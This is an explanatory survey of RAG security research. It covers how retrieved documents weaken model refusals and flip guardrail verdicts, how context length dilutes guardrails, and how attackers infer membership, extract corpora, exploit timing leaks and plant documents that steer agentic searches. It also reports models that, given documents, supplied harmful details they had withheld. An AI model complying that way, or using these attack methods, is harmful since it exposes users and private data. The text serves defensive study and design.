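An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 language models 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia. With the passages, they told the models to answer only from them. Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

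To check whether the harmful information came from the Wikipedia passages, An and colleagues had two language models screen them and then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. The passages included a harmful answer for only 5.3% of the questions. The table shows how often seven of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
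| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Of the unsafe answers that Llama 3 8B gave with retrieval, 81.8% followed safe documents. This share follows from the rates in the table and the frequency of each kind of document:

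$$\frac{0.947 \times 0.079}{0.947 \times 0.079 + 0.053 \times 0.315} \approx 0.82$$

The share of unsafe answers that followed safe documents is high mainly because safe documents were so common. An unsafe document was still about four times as likely as a safe one to precede an unsafe answer. Removing unsafe documents from the corpus would therefore help, but it would have prevented at most 18% of this model's unsafe answers.

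Gemma and Zephyr did not become less safe when given safe documents, but neither result is reassuring. Zephyr's developers had removed its safety training, so it already refused few requests. Gemma was poor at using documents. It refused to answer 22% of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answer, so many of its refusals were unrelated to safety.

The exact rates depend on which classifier labels the answers. Llama Guard 2 gave the same label as another safety classifier on 85% of answers. A plain refusal is easy to label safe, but a long answer gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm, so the measured increase may include some harmless answers. For some of the 16 risk categories, whether an answer is unsafe also depends on the application. Legal advice counted as unsafe, for example, but an application that searches legal statutes may be meant to answer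 legal questions.

### Possible explanations

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and saw two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. When asked how to evade the police in a car chase, Llama 3 8B took a passage about GPS trackers that police attach to fleeing cars and suggested using such trackers to escape. That advice is useless, but most of the other points in the answer came from none of the passages. They show the second pattern, in which the model added knowledge from its own weights that it had withheld when asked without documents.

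They suspect the cause is safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents. A request to summarise or combine sources looks different from those examples, so the model may treat it as an ordinary reading task. Once it starts answering, it may draw on all of its training data to be helpful. In the sick-leave example, the model might take the list of requirements from the page and fill in the rest of the fake note from that data.

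Another possible cause is the length of the context. A single document was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more documents led to more unsafe answers. But adding documents also adds text about the question's subject, so this experiment can't separate the effects of length and topic.

### Four conditions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, designed a test to separate these causes. They wrote harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles can answer, and used 346 of them in the experiment. Instead of running a retriever, they chose the documents themselves. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

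- No documents.
- One document that contains the harmful answer.
- Documents on the same topic that do not contain the answer, usually three.
- Random documents on harmless subjects such as gardening, also usually three.

Three safety classifiers judged each answer, which counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. They gave fewer harmful answers with random documents than with no documents, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't weaken refusals.

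The documents that were only on topic had mixed effects. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B gave harmful answers about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi-4 14B gave slightly more, though still very few. Only Qwen 2.5 7B gave substantially more. Without documents, it refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. Given documents on the topic, it first responded that the documents lacked the information, then listed steps anyway.

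Indira Saravanan and Fraser separately measured how often an answer contained the specific information the question asked for. This measures accuracy, but some accurate answers, such as descriptions of historical events, were not harmful.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
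| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The results for random documents should be read cautiously because the prompt told the models to answer only from the documents. When Phi-4 received pages about gardening and a question about causing fatal car accidents, it replied that the documents didn't cover the subject. Without documents, it had refused because the request was harmful. Both replies are safe, but the first doesn't show how the model would respond if the retriever found a relevant page. A company that counts refusals should therefore record the reason for each one.

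Indira Saravanan and Fraser confirm that retrieval can lead a model to give harmful answers that the documents don't contain, but they found this clearly in only one model out of five, while An and colleagues found large increases in most of theirs. The difference may come partly from the questions. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a misleading speech about climate change, which a model can do with any material on the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's newer benchmark asks for specific facts and leaves out legal, medical and other specialist advice. A model told to use only the retrieved documents can decline these questions simply because the documents don't contain the answer.

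The results also depend on which classifier judges the answers. In the newer benchmark, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud and scams, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% and WildGuard flagged 16.2%.

### Pages that warn against the request

Even a page that warns against a harmful act could weaken a refusal if the page's topic matters more than what it recommends. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this with 1,405 real web pages and 320 harmful requests. They rated how closely each page matched a request and whether the page opposed the request or helped with it. Eight open-weight models fetched a page and were then asked to carry out the request "based on the content". GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

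| Page | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off topic | 1.72 |
| On topic, opposes the request | 2.25 |
| On topic, neutral | 2.71 |
| On topic, helps with the request | 2.91 |

Pages that opposed the request raised the average score by 25%. The increase appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five. In one case, a page about evacuating a building after a bomb threat led a model to write a detailed threat that it had refused to write without the page. The harmful details were often not on the page, which fits the idea that the model supplied them from memory. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words but kept the page's opposing stance, the model refused again.

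Three models appear in both this study and RAG-Safety-Bench, and their results agree well. With opposing pages, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90, Gemma 3 12B stayed level, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a rise that could be chance. The weakness therefore seems to vary consistently between models. However, the study had to use different pages for each stance, so differences in length or source may explain part of the gap between warnings and helpful pages.

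In these tests the model called a tool to fetch the page, whereas a simple RAG application places documents directly in the context. When Nawal and colleagues placed the page directly in the context, the average score was 2.47, compared with 2.66 for the tool and 1.80 without a page. Most of the increase therefore came from the text itself. Shorter text also raised scores above the level without retrieval, by 0.58 points when the model received summaries and by 0.88 points when it received only the passages that best matched the request.

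Commercial models mostly showed smaller effects. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, but raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61, more than the average for the open models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. None of these studies reports testing a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models still have this weakness.

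A company can check its own application by asking a set of harmful questions with and without retrieval. Testing the model alone can make the application look safer or less safe than it is. An and colleagues took strings of text that had made Llama 3 8B answer harmful questions without documents, and found that most of them failed once the prompt included retrieved passages. Strings optimised with documents in the prompt worked better, but they were less effective when they changed which passages the retriever returned.

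### Guardrails that change their verdict

Guardrails are often language models themselves, so retrieved text may affect them too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models prompted to act as guardrails. Each one judged 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added. As output guardrails, they also judged 54,179 answers from eight language models. Only the text around the question changed between judgments of the same answer.

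The flip rate is the share of items on which the two verdicts differ. With $g$ for the guardrail, $x_i$ for a question and $x_i^{+}$ for the same question with documents added, it is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[g(x_i) \neq g(x_i^{+})\right]$$

Nobody has to label the items to calculate this rate, but it doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. Suppose a guardrail judges 100 harmful questions as follows:

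| | Flagged with documents | Not flagged with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged alone | 72 | 8 |
| Not flagged alone | 3 | 17 |

Eleven verdicts changed, so the flip rate is 11%. Eight of the 11 went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right, so the miss rate rose from 20% to 25%. If five verdicts had changed in each direction, the flip rate would have been almost the same, at 10%, but the miss rate would have stayed at 20%.

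In the experiment, input guardrails changed their verdict on 10.9% of harmful questions on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed the most, at 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of its changes were from right to wrong, which implies that its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. Output guardrails changed 8.4% of their verdicts. The answers had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong. That sample had only 30 changes per guardrail, and for Llama Guard 3 most of the changes were corrections.

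A single document caused most of the changed verdicts, and using ten added few more. Random documents also changed verdicts. For input guardrails, relevant documents caused more changes than random ones in some models and fewer in others. In the answering models, by contrast, off-topic text did little harm.

The researchers repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions that sound suspicious. Adding documents changed about 14% of the input guardrails' verdicts on these questions, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. Encyclopedia text seems to shift verdicts towards "safe", which corrects false alarms on harmless questions but also makes guardrails miss harmful ones. Adding documents to an input guardrail therefore works somewhat like loosening its threshold.

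Two general remedies had little effect. Giving the larger GPT-oss model more time to reason lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller model often used up its token limit before it reached a verdict. Rewriting the prompt to tell the guardrails to ignore retrieved passages reduced the number of flips for all five output guardrails and three of the five input guardrails. But among the flips that remained, the share that went from right to wrong rose for four of the five input guardrails.

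### Longer contexts

Ten of these Wikipedia passages total roughly 2,000 words, and OpenAI's file search can pass about 12,000 words to the model. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guardrails on texts of 256 to 32,768 words by placing a short piece of unsafe text among harmless Wikipedia passages. Across 15 guardrail configurations, the share of unsafe texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest length to the longest. Llama Guard 3 caught 66% at 256 words, 26% at 4,096 and 14.5% at 32,768. The share of safe texts labelled correctly barely changed.

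Most of the loss came from dilution, because the unsafe text made up a smaller share of the whole. To separate this from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues filled some texts with copies of the unsafe passage instead of harmless material. At the longest length, guardrails caught 68% of these texts, compared with 25% of the diluted ones. The models' internal attention to the unsafe passage also dropped as the harmless text grew.

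In this test, the unsafe text could be anywhere in the context and was unmarked, whereas the template in a RAG application usually marks where the question begins. Guardrails also differ a great deal, and a version of GPT-oss trained for safety classification dropped only from 84% to 69%. The results are still a reason to avoid using a guardrail to classify the whole context at once.

### What the guardrail should read

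A developer must decide whether to give the guardrail only the question and answer or the documents as well. Nawal and colleagues tested several options with Llama Guard 3 on their collection of web pages.

| What Llama Guard 3 read | Result |
|---|---|
| The page alone | Flagged 18.8% of pages that opposed the request and 39.4% of pages that helped with it |
| The harmful request and the page | Flagged 86.1% of pairs, and none of 488 harmless pairs |
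| A neutral request for a summary and the page | Flagged 35.0% of pairs |
| The harmful request and the answer | Harmful answers remained in 5.1% of cases with retrieval and 3.6% without; false-positive rate of 21–25% |

The second and third rows suggest that the guardrail's verdict depended mostly on the request. The guardrail usually caught openly harmful requests, and might have done so without the page. It flagged far fewer of the same pages when the request was neutral. Not all the pages it didn't flag were misses, since a summary of a safety warning may be harmless.

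A guardrail that checks only the question misses any harm that depends on a document. "Give me the steps in the attached file" is a normal request if the file explains how to apply for leave, but not if it explains how to make a weapon. Checking the answer too usually solves this, because the answer contains the steps. But some answers are still ambiguous, such as "Yes, you can combine the two products on that page," which is dangerous or harmless depending on the products.

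A guardrail that also reads the documents could resolve that ambiguity, but it is vulnerable to the changed verdicts and dilution that these studies measured. It would also read any instructions an attacker had hidden in a document, and those could target the guardrail itself. It may also flag an answer for content that appears only in the document, such as a historical account of a crime.

For most questions, a safety classifier should by default judge only the question and the answer, without the documents. Separate filters can check the documents for false claims and hidden instructions. A groundedness check needs the documents, so it should run separately and give its own verdict.

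The developer could also run the guardrail twice, with and without documents, and block the request if either run flags it. In the example with 100 harmful questions, this would catch 83, compared with 80 for the question alone and 75 with documents. It would also cause more false alarms, because a harmless question would have to pass both runs. This would cancel the benefit of including documents with harmless questions, where they corrected more verdicts than they made wrong.

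When an answer makes sense only alongside a document, the developer can give the guardrail only the passage the answer cites. Chen and colleagues found that removing everything except the unsafe passage raised the share of unsafe texts caught from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random text instead lowered it to 24%. They knew where the unsafe passage was, but an application has to rely on the model's citations, which may point to the wrong passage. If the citations are missing or unreliable, the developer can split the documents into chunks and have the guardrail judge the question and answer with one chunk at a time. This limits dilution, but it requires a separate call for each chunk and creates more chances for false alarms.

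## Private documents disclosed through answers

An accurate answer can still contain something the user has no right to read. Suppose a company's corpus includes employees' parental-leave requests, some with medical notes attached. An employee asks how to request leave, and the assistant gives a colleague's request as an example, including her due date and a pregnancy complication. The request ranked high because it resembled the question, and the similarity score doesn't depend on who is asking, so the disclosure happened without an attack.

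### How permissions get lost

Ingestion software has to open every file it indexes, so companies often give it an account with broad access. If the software stores only the text and the embeddings, the index has no record of who could open each original file. Anyone who can use the assistant can then get answers from everything the ingestion account could read.

Copying permissions into the index helps only while the copies are up to date. The usual method stores an access label with every chunk, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a policy change then requires rewriting the label on every affected chunk. If a manager leaves the personnel department, she may lose access to the original folder the same day, but the index keeps her old rights until its next update.

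A provider that serves several customers, called tenants, from one shared index can expose one company's documents to another if a single search omits the tenant's label. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes the alternative of keeping a separate index for each group of permissions. This gives stronger separation, but the provider has to duplicate any document that belongs to several groups.

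Cached answers can bypass permission checks. Suppose a personnel officer asks who will be on parental leave this spring, and the application caches the answer. If another employee asks the same question, the application may return the cached answer without retrieving any documents or checking permissions. Shared chat channels have the same weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes assistants that check permissions at retrieval but not for everyone who sees the output.

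*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that every participant must have access to all the information behind an answer. If $A(z)$ is the set of people who may read document $z$, and $V$ is the set of people who will see the answer, the condition is

$$V \subseteq A(z_1) \cap \dots \cap A(z_k)$$

For a cached answer, $V$ is the person asking now, and the application should use current permissions instead of the ones that applied when it saved the answer.

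### Filtering before and after ranking

An application can apply permissions before or after it ranks the documents. Filtering first means that the retriever ranks only the documents that the reader $r$ may open:

$$\text{top-}k_{\,z \in \mathcal{C}\,:\, r \in A(z)}\ \text{sim}(x, z)$$

Filtering afterwards means that it ranks the whole corpus and then drops the forbidden results:

$$\{\, z \in \text{top-}k_{\,z \in \mathcal{C}}\ \text{sim}(x, z) : r \in A(z) \,\}$$

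Suppose the five best matches for the employee's question are the guide to filing a request, the official policy and three colleagues' requests.

| Order | What the model reads | What the employee can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | The guide, the policy and the three requests | Anything in the requests |
| Filter after ranking | The guide and the policy | That hidden documents matched the question, if the number of sources or the wording of a refusal gives it away |
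| Filter before ranking | The guide, the policy and the next three pages the employee may open | Private details in documents with a wrong label, or in pages that the employee may open |

The difference matters more for a question such as "Has Maria asked for parental leave?" If the filter runs after ranking, the assistant might reply "You don't have access to those documents" when a request exists and "I found nothing" when it doesn't, so either reply reveals the answer. If the filter runs before ranking, Maria's request is never a candidate, and the reply can be the same whether or not the request exists.

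OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open permission system, describes how an application can either check each candidate document or make a single request for the list of documents the user may read. Both methods look up permissions when the user asks, which avoids stale labels. But an application that uses the list only to trim search results is still filtering after ranking.

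In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) tested permission checks before ranking on a personal assistant's stored memory, using 10,000 invented histories of conversations among several people. Without the check, 82% of contexts contained forbidden facts. With it, none of 200,000 contexts did, which largely follows from the rule itself, provided the identities and labels are correct. More surprisingly, the share of permitted facts that appeared in the top five results rose by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts no longer took up places.

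*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of RAG defences. In one study, fetching documents first and checking permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text on 86.1% of queries. In another, a rule enforced inside the database reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% of 1,000 queries to zero. Filters that infer permissions from language did worse, and one found only 74% of confidential material when users left out the project's name.

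A filter before ranking also needs a safe default for unlabelled documents. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in their test and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open, models again copied protected passages word for word in 9.4–12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would have prevented this, but it would also have hidden some pages that everyone may read.

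Even when a filter removes every forbidden document after the search, the search engine's behaviour can reveal information about those documents. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, studied two such leaks. In the text-search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the relevance score of a document the user is allowed to read depends partly on how many documents in the corpus, including hidden ones, contain the same words. In the database PostgreSQL, a query that matches hidden rows takes slightly longer because the database must check and discard them. By timing many queries, Espiritu and Cash recovered over 99.9% of a million hidden identity numbers from a test table in about two and a half hours.

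They then sorted the database index by tenant first and rewrote the access rule so that the database applied it during the search. Together, but not separately, these changes reduced the timing test's accuracy from 100% to about 50%, the same as guessing. An assistant that shows only a written answer hides scores and makes timing harder to measure, but staff who can query the underlying search engine directly may see both.

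### What an attacker can learn by asking questions

Permission checks don't prevent copying by users who are allowed only to ask questions about the documents. For example, a publisher may let subscribers question a legal database but forbid them to reproduce it. Only 16 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed considered an attacker with legitimate access.

The smallest disclosure is whether a particular document is in the corpus. Researchers call working this out membership inference. Suppose a journalist has a leaked memo about planned redundancies and wants to know whether it is genuine. If answers from the company's assistant suggest that the memo is in its corpus, the memo is probably genuine. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), an early study, tested for membership by asking the application whether a text was in its context, a question that filters can easily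 recognise.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead asked 30 ordinary yes-or-no questions that someone could answer reliably only with the document. If $r_i$ is the application's reply, $g_i$ the correct answer and $n$ the number of questions, the document's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = \text{unknown}]\right)$$

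With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.5, an application that gets 26 of 30 questions right and says "I don't know" twice scores 0.83. One that gets 12 right and says "I don't know" 14 times scores 0.17, which suggests it doesn't have the document.

The experiment tested the attack on 1,000 documents inside and 1,000 outside each of three scientific and medical corpora. The application rewrote every question and retrieved three documents. Two detectors of suspicious prompts flagged only 1% and 5% of the questions. Across four answering models, the attack distinguished documents in the corpus from those outside it with an AUROC between 0.927 and 0.995. However, if the attacker accepted wrongly identifying only 1% of absent documents as present, the attack would have identified between 26% and 91% of those present, depending on the corpus and model. The attack also works less well when the model can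 answer the questions from its own knowledge.

Extracting a chosen record means recovering facts the attacker doesn't already have. Liu and colleagues tested this on 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. The attacker could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, including any refusals and deletions. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three, though the sample was small (95% interval for the second figure: 37% to 61%). *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (2025) tests a related task, identifying which sentences of an answer came from the private corpus, and reports success rates of over 91% on a single subject and 83% across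 several.

In the broadest attack, the attacker tries to recover as much of an unknown corpus as possible. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) automatically generated varied queries without knowledge of the application's internals and steered them towards subjects that earlier queries had missed. The method outperformed the other attacks on four of five defended applications, extracting 50.7–96.3% of the corpus. It needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier attacks to extract half of a corpus. *ALDEN* (2026) also improved extraction by spreading queries over different topics, using a running estimate of what the corpus covers.

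### Recovering text from embeddings

An intruder who copies the index may be able to recover private text without using the application. In an attack called embedding inversion, a model trained to reverse the encoder reconstructs some of the original text from the stored embeddings. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, encrypting the embeddings while preserving the distances between them lowered the similarity between reconstructed and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale.

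Deleting a document may not delete its embedding. Some indexes only mark the embedding as deleted and keep it until an operator rebuilds the index, so someone could still recover a withdrawn medical note from it. A company should therefore protect embeddings as it protects the documents they came from, although encrypting them does not stop the model from quoting a retrieved page.

### Checks on each answer

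An application should first check permissions when it retrieves documents, because by the time it removes private text from an answer, the model has already received that text. It can then check the answer to limit what a permitted document discloses.

A copying limit compares the answer with the retrieved documents and removes long matching passages. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models without this limit copied passages of 20 tokens in 64–89% of cases where quotation was forbidden. The eight-word filter reduced this to zero, but the same filter let through nearly half the hidden facts. A paraphrase such as "Maria is due in May" discloses as much as the original sentence. A copying limit therefore helps protect an author's wording but is weak protection for the facts in a medical note.

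Detectors of personal data look for details such as names, telephone numbers and email addresses, either by their format or with a trained model. They would miss "the head of the Leeds office starts treatment in March", which identifies someone without naming them. Protection also varies by language. Liu and colleagues describe a filter on questions that blocked attempts to extract personal data in English, but leakage remained at 7.5% for Arabic and 17.5% for Swahili.

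Stricter settings can make the application much less useful. One defence withheld passages according to their distance from the question. This reduced copying, but it also lowered the ROUGE-L overlap between the application's answers and the reference answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

### Monitoring across a user's queries

Checking each answer separately misses private information that a user extracts over several questions, because no single answer needs to reveal much. Suppose an employee asks which projects need cover this spring, who normally runs one of them, and when that person returns. Each answer could be suitable for a team calendar, but together they may reveal a colleague's parental leave.

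The same applies to a whole corpus. If the company has $N$ pages and each question brings $k$ random pages into the context, the expected share that has reached the context after $q$ questions is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^q$$

If each question retrieves five pages at random from a collection of 10,000, 1,000 questions will retrieve about 39% of the collection. An attacker who gets five new pages every time will retrieve 50%. At 50 questions a day, either attack takes 20 days. These percentages are upper limits on disclosure, since an answer rarely repeats everything in the retrieved pages. But a filter that checks each question separately would classify all 1,000 as ordinary requests.

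A monitor can instead keep a list of the documents retrieved for each user. If a user retrieves an unusually large share of the corpus, or keeps retrieving new documents, this suggests an attempt to copy the corpus. Membership inference tends to retrieve the same document repeatedly. In the experiments by Naseh and colleagues, 93–99% of the questions about a document in the corpus retrieved that document even after query rewriting, so 30 questions would usually return it at least 27 times. If the document is not in the corpus, the monitor can only look for a run of closely related questions.

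Neither pattern proves an attack. A new employee may read widely, and someone planning parental leave may ask about the same policy for a week. An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts. There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in such cases, since only 11 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed let the attacker ask a series of questions and adapt to the replies.

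Xu and colleagues describe SEAL-Tag, one of the two defences in their survey aimed at extraction over many queries. It labels the evidence behind each answer and combines the labels over a series of questions, to limit what a user can piece together. The other, DP-SynRAG, replaces the corpus with artificial text produced under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one document can affect the output. For two corpora $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{C}'$ that differ by one document, the basic form of the limit is

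$$P(y \mid \mathcal{C}) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(y \mid \mathcal{C}')$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. Each question answered from the real corpus normally uses up some of this allowance, whereas an artificial corpus uses it only once, when the developer creates it.

Another system, Private-RAG, gives each document its own privacy allowance and stops retrieving the document once the allowance runs out. Liu and colleagues report that it answered hundreds of questions with $\varepsilon$ at about 10, whereas adding up the privacy loss from each question would have required about 1,000. A limit of 10 is still loose, because it allows an answer to be about 22,000 times more likely with a document than without it. The method also suits personal records better than company policies, because the official parental-leave page could be among the first documents to use up its allowance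 and stop being retrieved.

To monitor across queries, the company must keep a trace, a record of every step taken to produce an answer. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording the query, the user's identity, the permission decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. A trace that also stores the retrieved text is a second copy of the private documents. If the application filters after ranking, the trace may include documents the user was not allowed to see. The questions can be sensitive too, such as one about leave after a miscarriage. Traces therefore need the same access controls and deletion rules as the documents, and storing identifiers instead of full text leaves fewer copies to protect.

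## Checking rewritten queries, repeated searches and stored memory

In the earlier examples, the assistant searched once and then answered. Many current systems let the model search several times, write each query itself and decide when to stop, a design called agentic RAG. Deep-research products, which write long reports with citations, work this way. In these systems, a bad document can change what the model reads next. Some systems also store notes for later conversations, so a bad document can continue to have effects after someone deletes it.

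Let $q_t$ be the query in round $t$, $D_t$ the documents it returns, and $n_t$ the model's notes after reading them. With $f$ for the step that writes a query and $g$ for the step that updates the notes, each round works like this:

$$q_t = f(x, n_{t-1}), \qquad D_t = \text{top-}k_{\,z \in \mathcal{C}}\ \text{sim}(q_t, z), \qquad n_t = g(n_{t-1}, D_t)$$

A document in $D_1$ affects the notes $n_1$, which affect the query $q_2$. The document can therefore influence the second search even if that search doesn't return it. A filter that checks only the final set of documents would miss this influence.

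### What can go wrong at each step

| Step | Failure without an attack | What an attacker gains | What to record | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | The model drops a condition | Private details, if the attacker can see the queries | The question and every rewritten query | Whether names, dates and conditions survive |
| Searching | The current policy doesn't appear | A forged page in the results, or a genuine page missing from them | Document versions, ranks, scores and the retriever's version | Whether known pages still appear |
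| Reading and taking notes | A note loses an exception or its source | A false claim detached from the forged page | Each note, with the documents the model had in front of it | Whether removing one document changes the notes |
| Deciding whether to search again | The model stops early or repeats itself | A misdirected search, an early stop or extra cost | The decision, the stated reason and the number of rounds | Questions with missing or conflicting evidence |
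| Calling a tool | The model enters the wrong date or recipient | An action the user didn't request | The tool, its inputs, its result and the permission used | Planted instructions in a test account |
| Storing a memory | A temporary fact becomes permanent | Influence over later conversations | The text, its source, its owner and an expiry date | Later conversations on the same and other subjects |

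The limits on actions described earlier apply to every tool call, whichever round it comes from.

Errors in query rewriting are hard to see in the answer. If an employee asks about leave after an adoption and the model searches for "parental leave length", the assistant may accurately report the rules for birth parents. A groundedness check would pass this answer because a retrieved page supports it. A developer can test for the error by using pairs of questions that differ in one condition and checking that the rewritten queries differ too.

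Queries can also disclose private information when the assistant searches the web. An employee's question about leave after a miscarriage might become a query that includes the condition, the town and the employer. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only the query logs but can infer the purpose of the research, the answers to private questions and claims in the documents. Agents that did better at their tasks tended to put more context into their queries and so leaked more. A permission filter on the corpus doesn't prevent this, because the employee may be entitled to see every detail in the query. The application has to remove private details before the query leaves the company.

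The retriever can be malicious, for instance if a company downloads one an attacker has altered. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies retrievers that hide supporting evidence, prolong the search or keep returning one document the attacker chose. That document can already be in the corpus, so a filter for forged documents would not catch it. Limiting the number of search rounds keeps the retriever from prolonging the search indefinitely. To check for hidden evidence, the developer can regularly run a fixed set of questions and confirm that the retriever returns the expected pages.

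### One bad document in two searches

An employee whose leave starts on 1 May asks when they are due back at work. The forged page gives 6 weeks of leave and attributes them to a "flexible leave scheme" that doesn't exist. A trace of the answer might look like this:

| Step | Content | Text available to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | "parental leave entitlement" | The question |
| 2. Results | Official policy, forged page, three others | |
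| 3. Note | "6 weeks under the flexible leave scheme" | The five pages from step 2 |
| 4. Query | "flexible leave scheme return date" | The question and the note |
| 5. Results | Forged page, page on returning to work, three others | |
| 6. Answer | "You are due back on 12 June" | The note and the pages from step 5 |

With 16 weeks of leave, the correct date is 21 August. The official policy appeared in the first search, but it doesn't mention a flexible leave scheme, so it ranked too low in the second. The model then wrote its summary from a false note and pages selected by a misleading query. If a filter had removed the forged page from the second results, the note would still have contained the wrong figure of 6 weeks. An abandoned draft of a flexible leave scheme could cause the same error.

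Repeated searching also gives a bad document more chances to enter the context, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out. If each search had an independent 10% chance of returning a planted page, six searches would return at least one 47% of the time. But further searches can find genuine pages that correct the error, and the evidence is mixed on which effect is stronger.

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two agentic designs, each with two open models, on three collections of questions that need several facts to answer. Passages made with the PoisonedRAG method produced the attacker's answer on only 0–10% of questions, far below the method's rates in single-search applications. Documents written to steer the agent's follow-up queries produced that answer on 23–78%. Search by search, these documents led the agent from the original question to a subject on which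 only the attacker had published anything.

PoisonedRAG's low success rates make these agents look more resistant than they were. The attacker's answer in this test was a harmful response, which is easier to reject than a plausible wrong figure. The planted passages also lowered accuracy when they failed to produce that answer. In one setting, the attack succeeded on only 2% of questions, but the share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 58% to 35%. RAG Security Bench also found that multi-step designs remained vulnerable.

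Choi and colleagues' attacker observes the queries that the system shows its users, then writes documents that each begin with one of those queries. A search for copied queries would probably catch these documents, as it caught the copied questions in PoisonedRAG. Hiding intermediate queries from users would also make the attack harder, because the queries can differ each time an agent runs and the attacker would have to guess them.

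The same websites may still come up repeatedly. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured this with 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites where users write the content, such as forums, supplied 17–23% of the addresses that three open agents retrieved. An attacker who doesn't know the exact query could add a comment to a page that often appears for its subject.

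Documents that made plausible false claims were much more successful than the PoisonedRAG passages in Choi and colleagues' test. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 100 tasks and added documents that supported a false conclusion. They tested two open agent designs, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. Adding one document raised the average share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Adding more did not consistently raise it further, and a document's position in the search results made little difference.

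The timing of the false document mattered more. The open agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was present from the start, and in 44.2% when it appeared while they were gathering evidence. The rate rose sharply when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A late document leaves less chance for further searches to contradict it, so an application should check new evidence again before writing the answer. The model DeepSeek-V4 Pro both wrote the false documents and judged the reports, though the researchers compared its judgments with people's.

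### Models that grade their own documents

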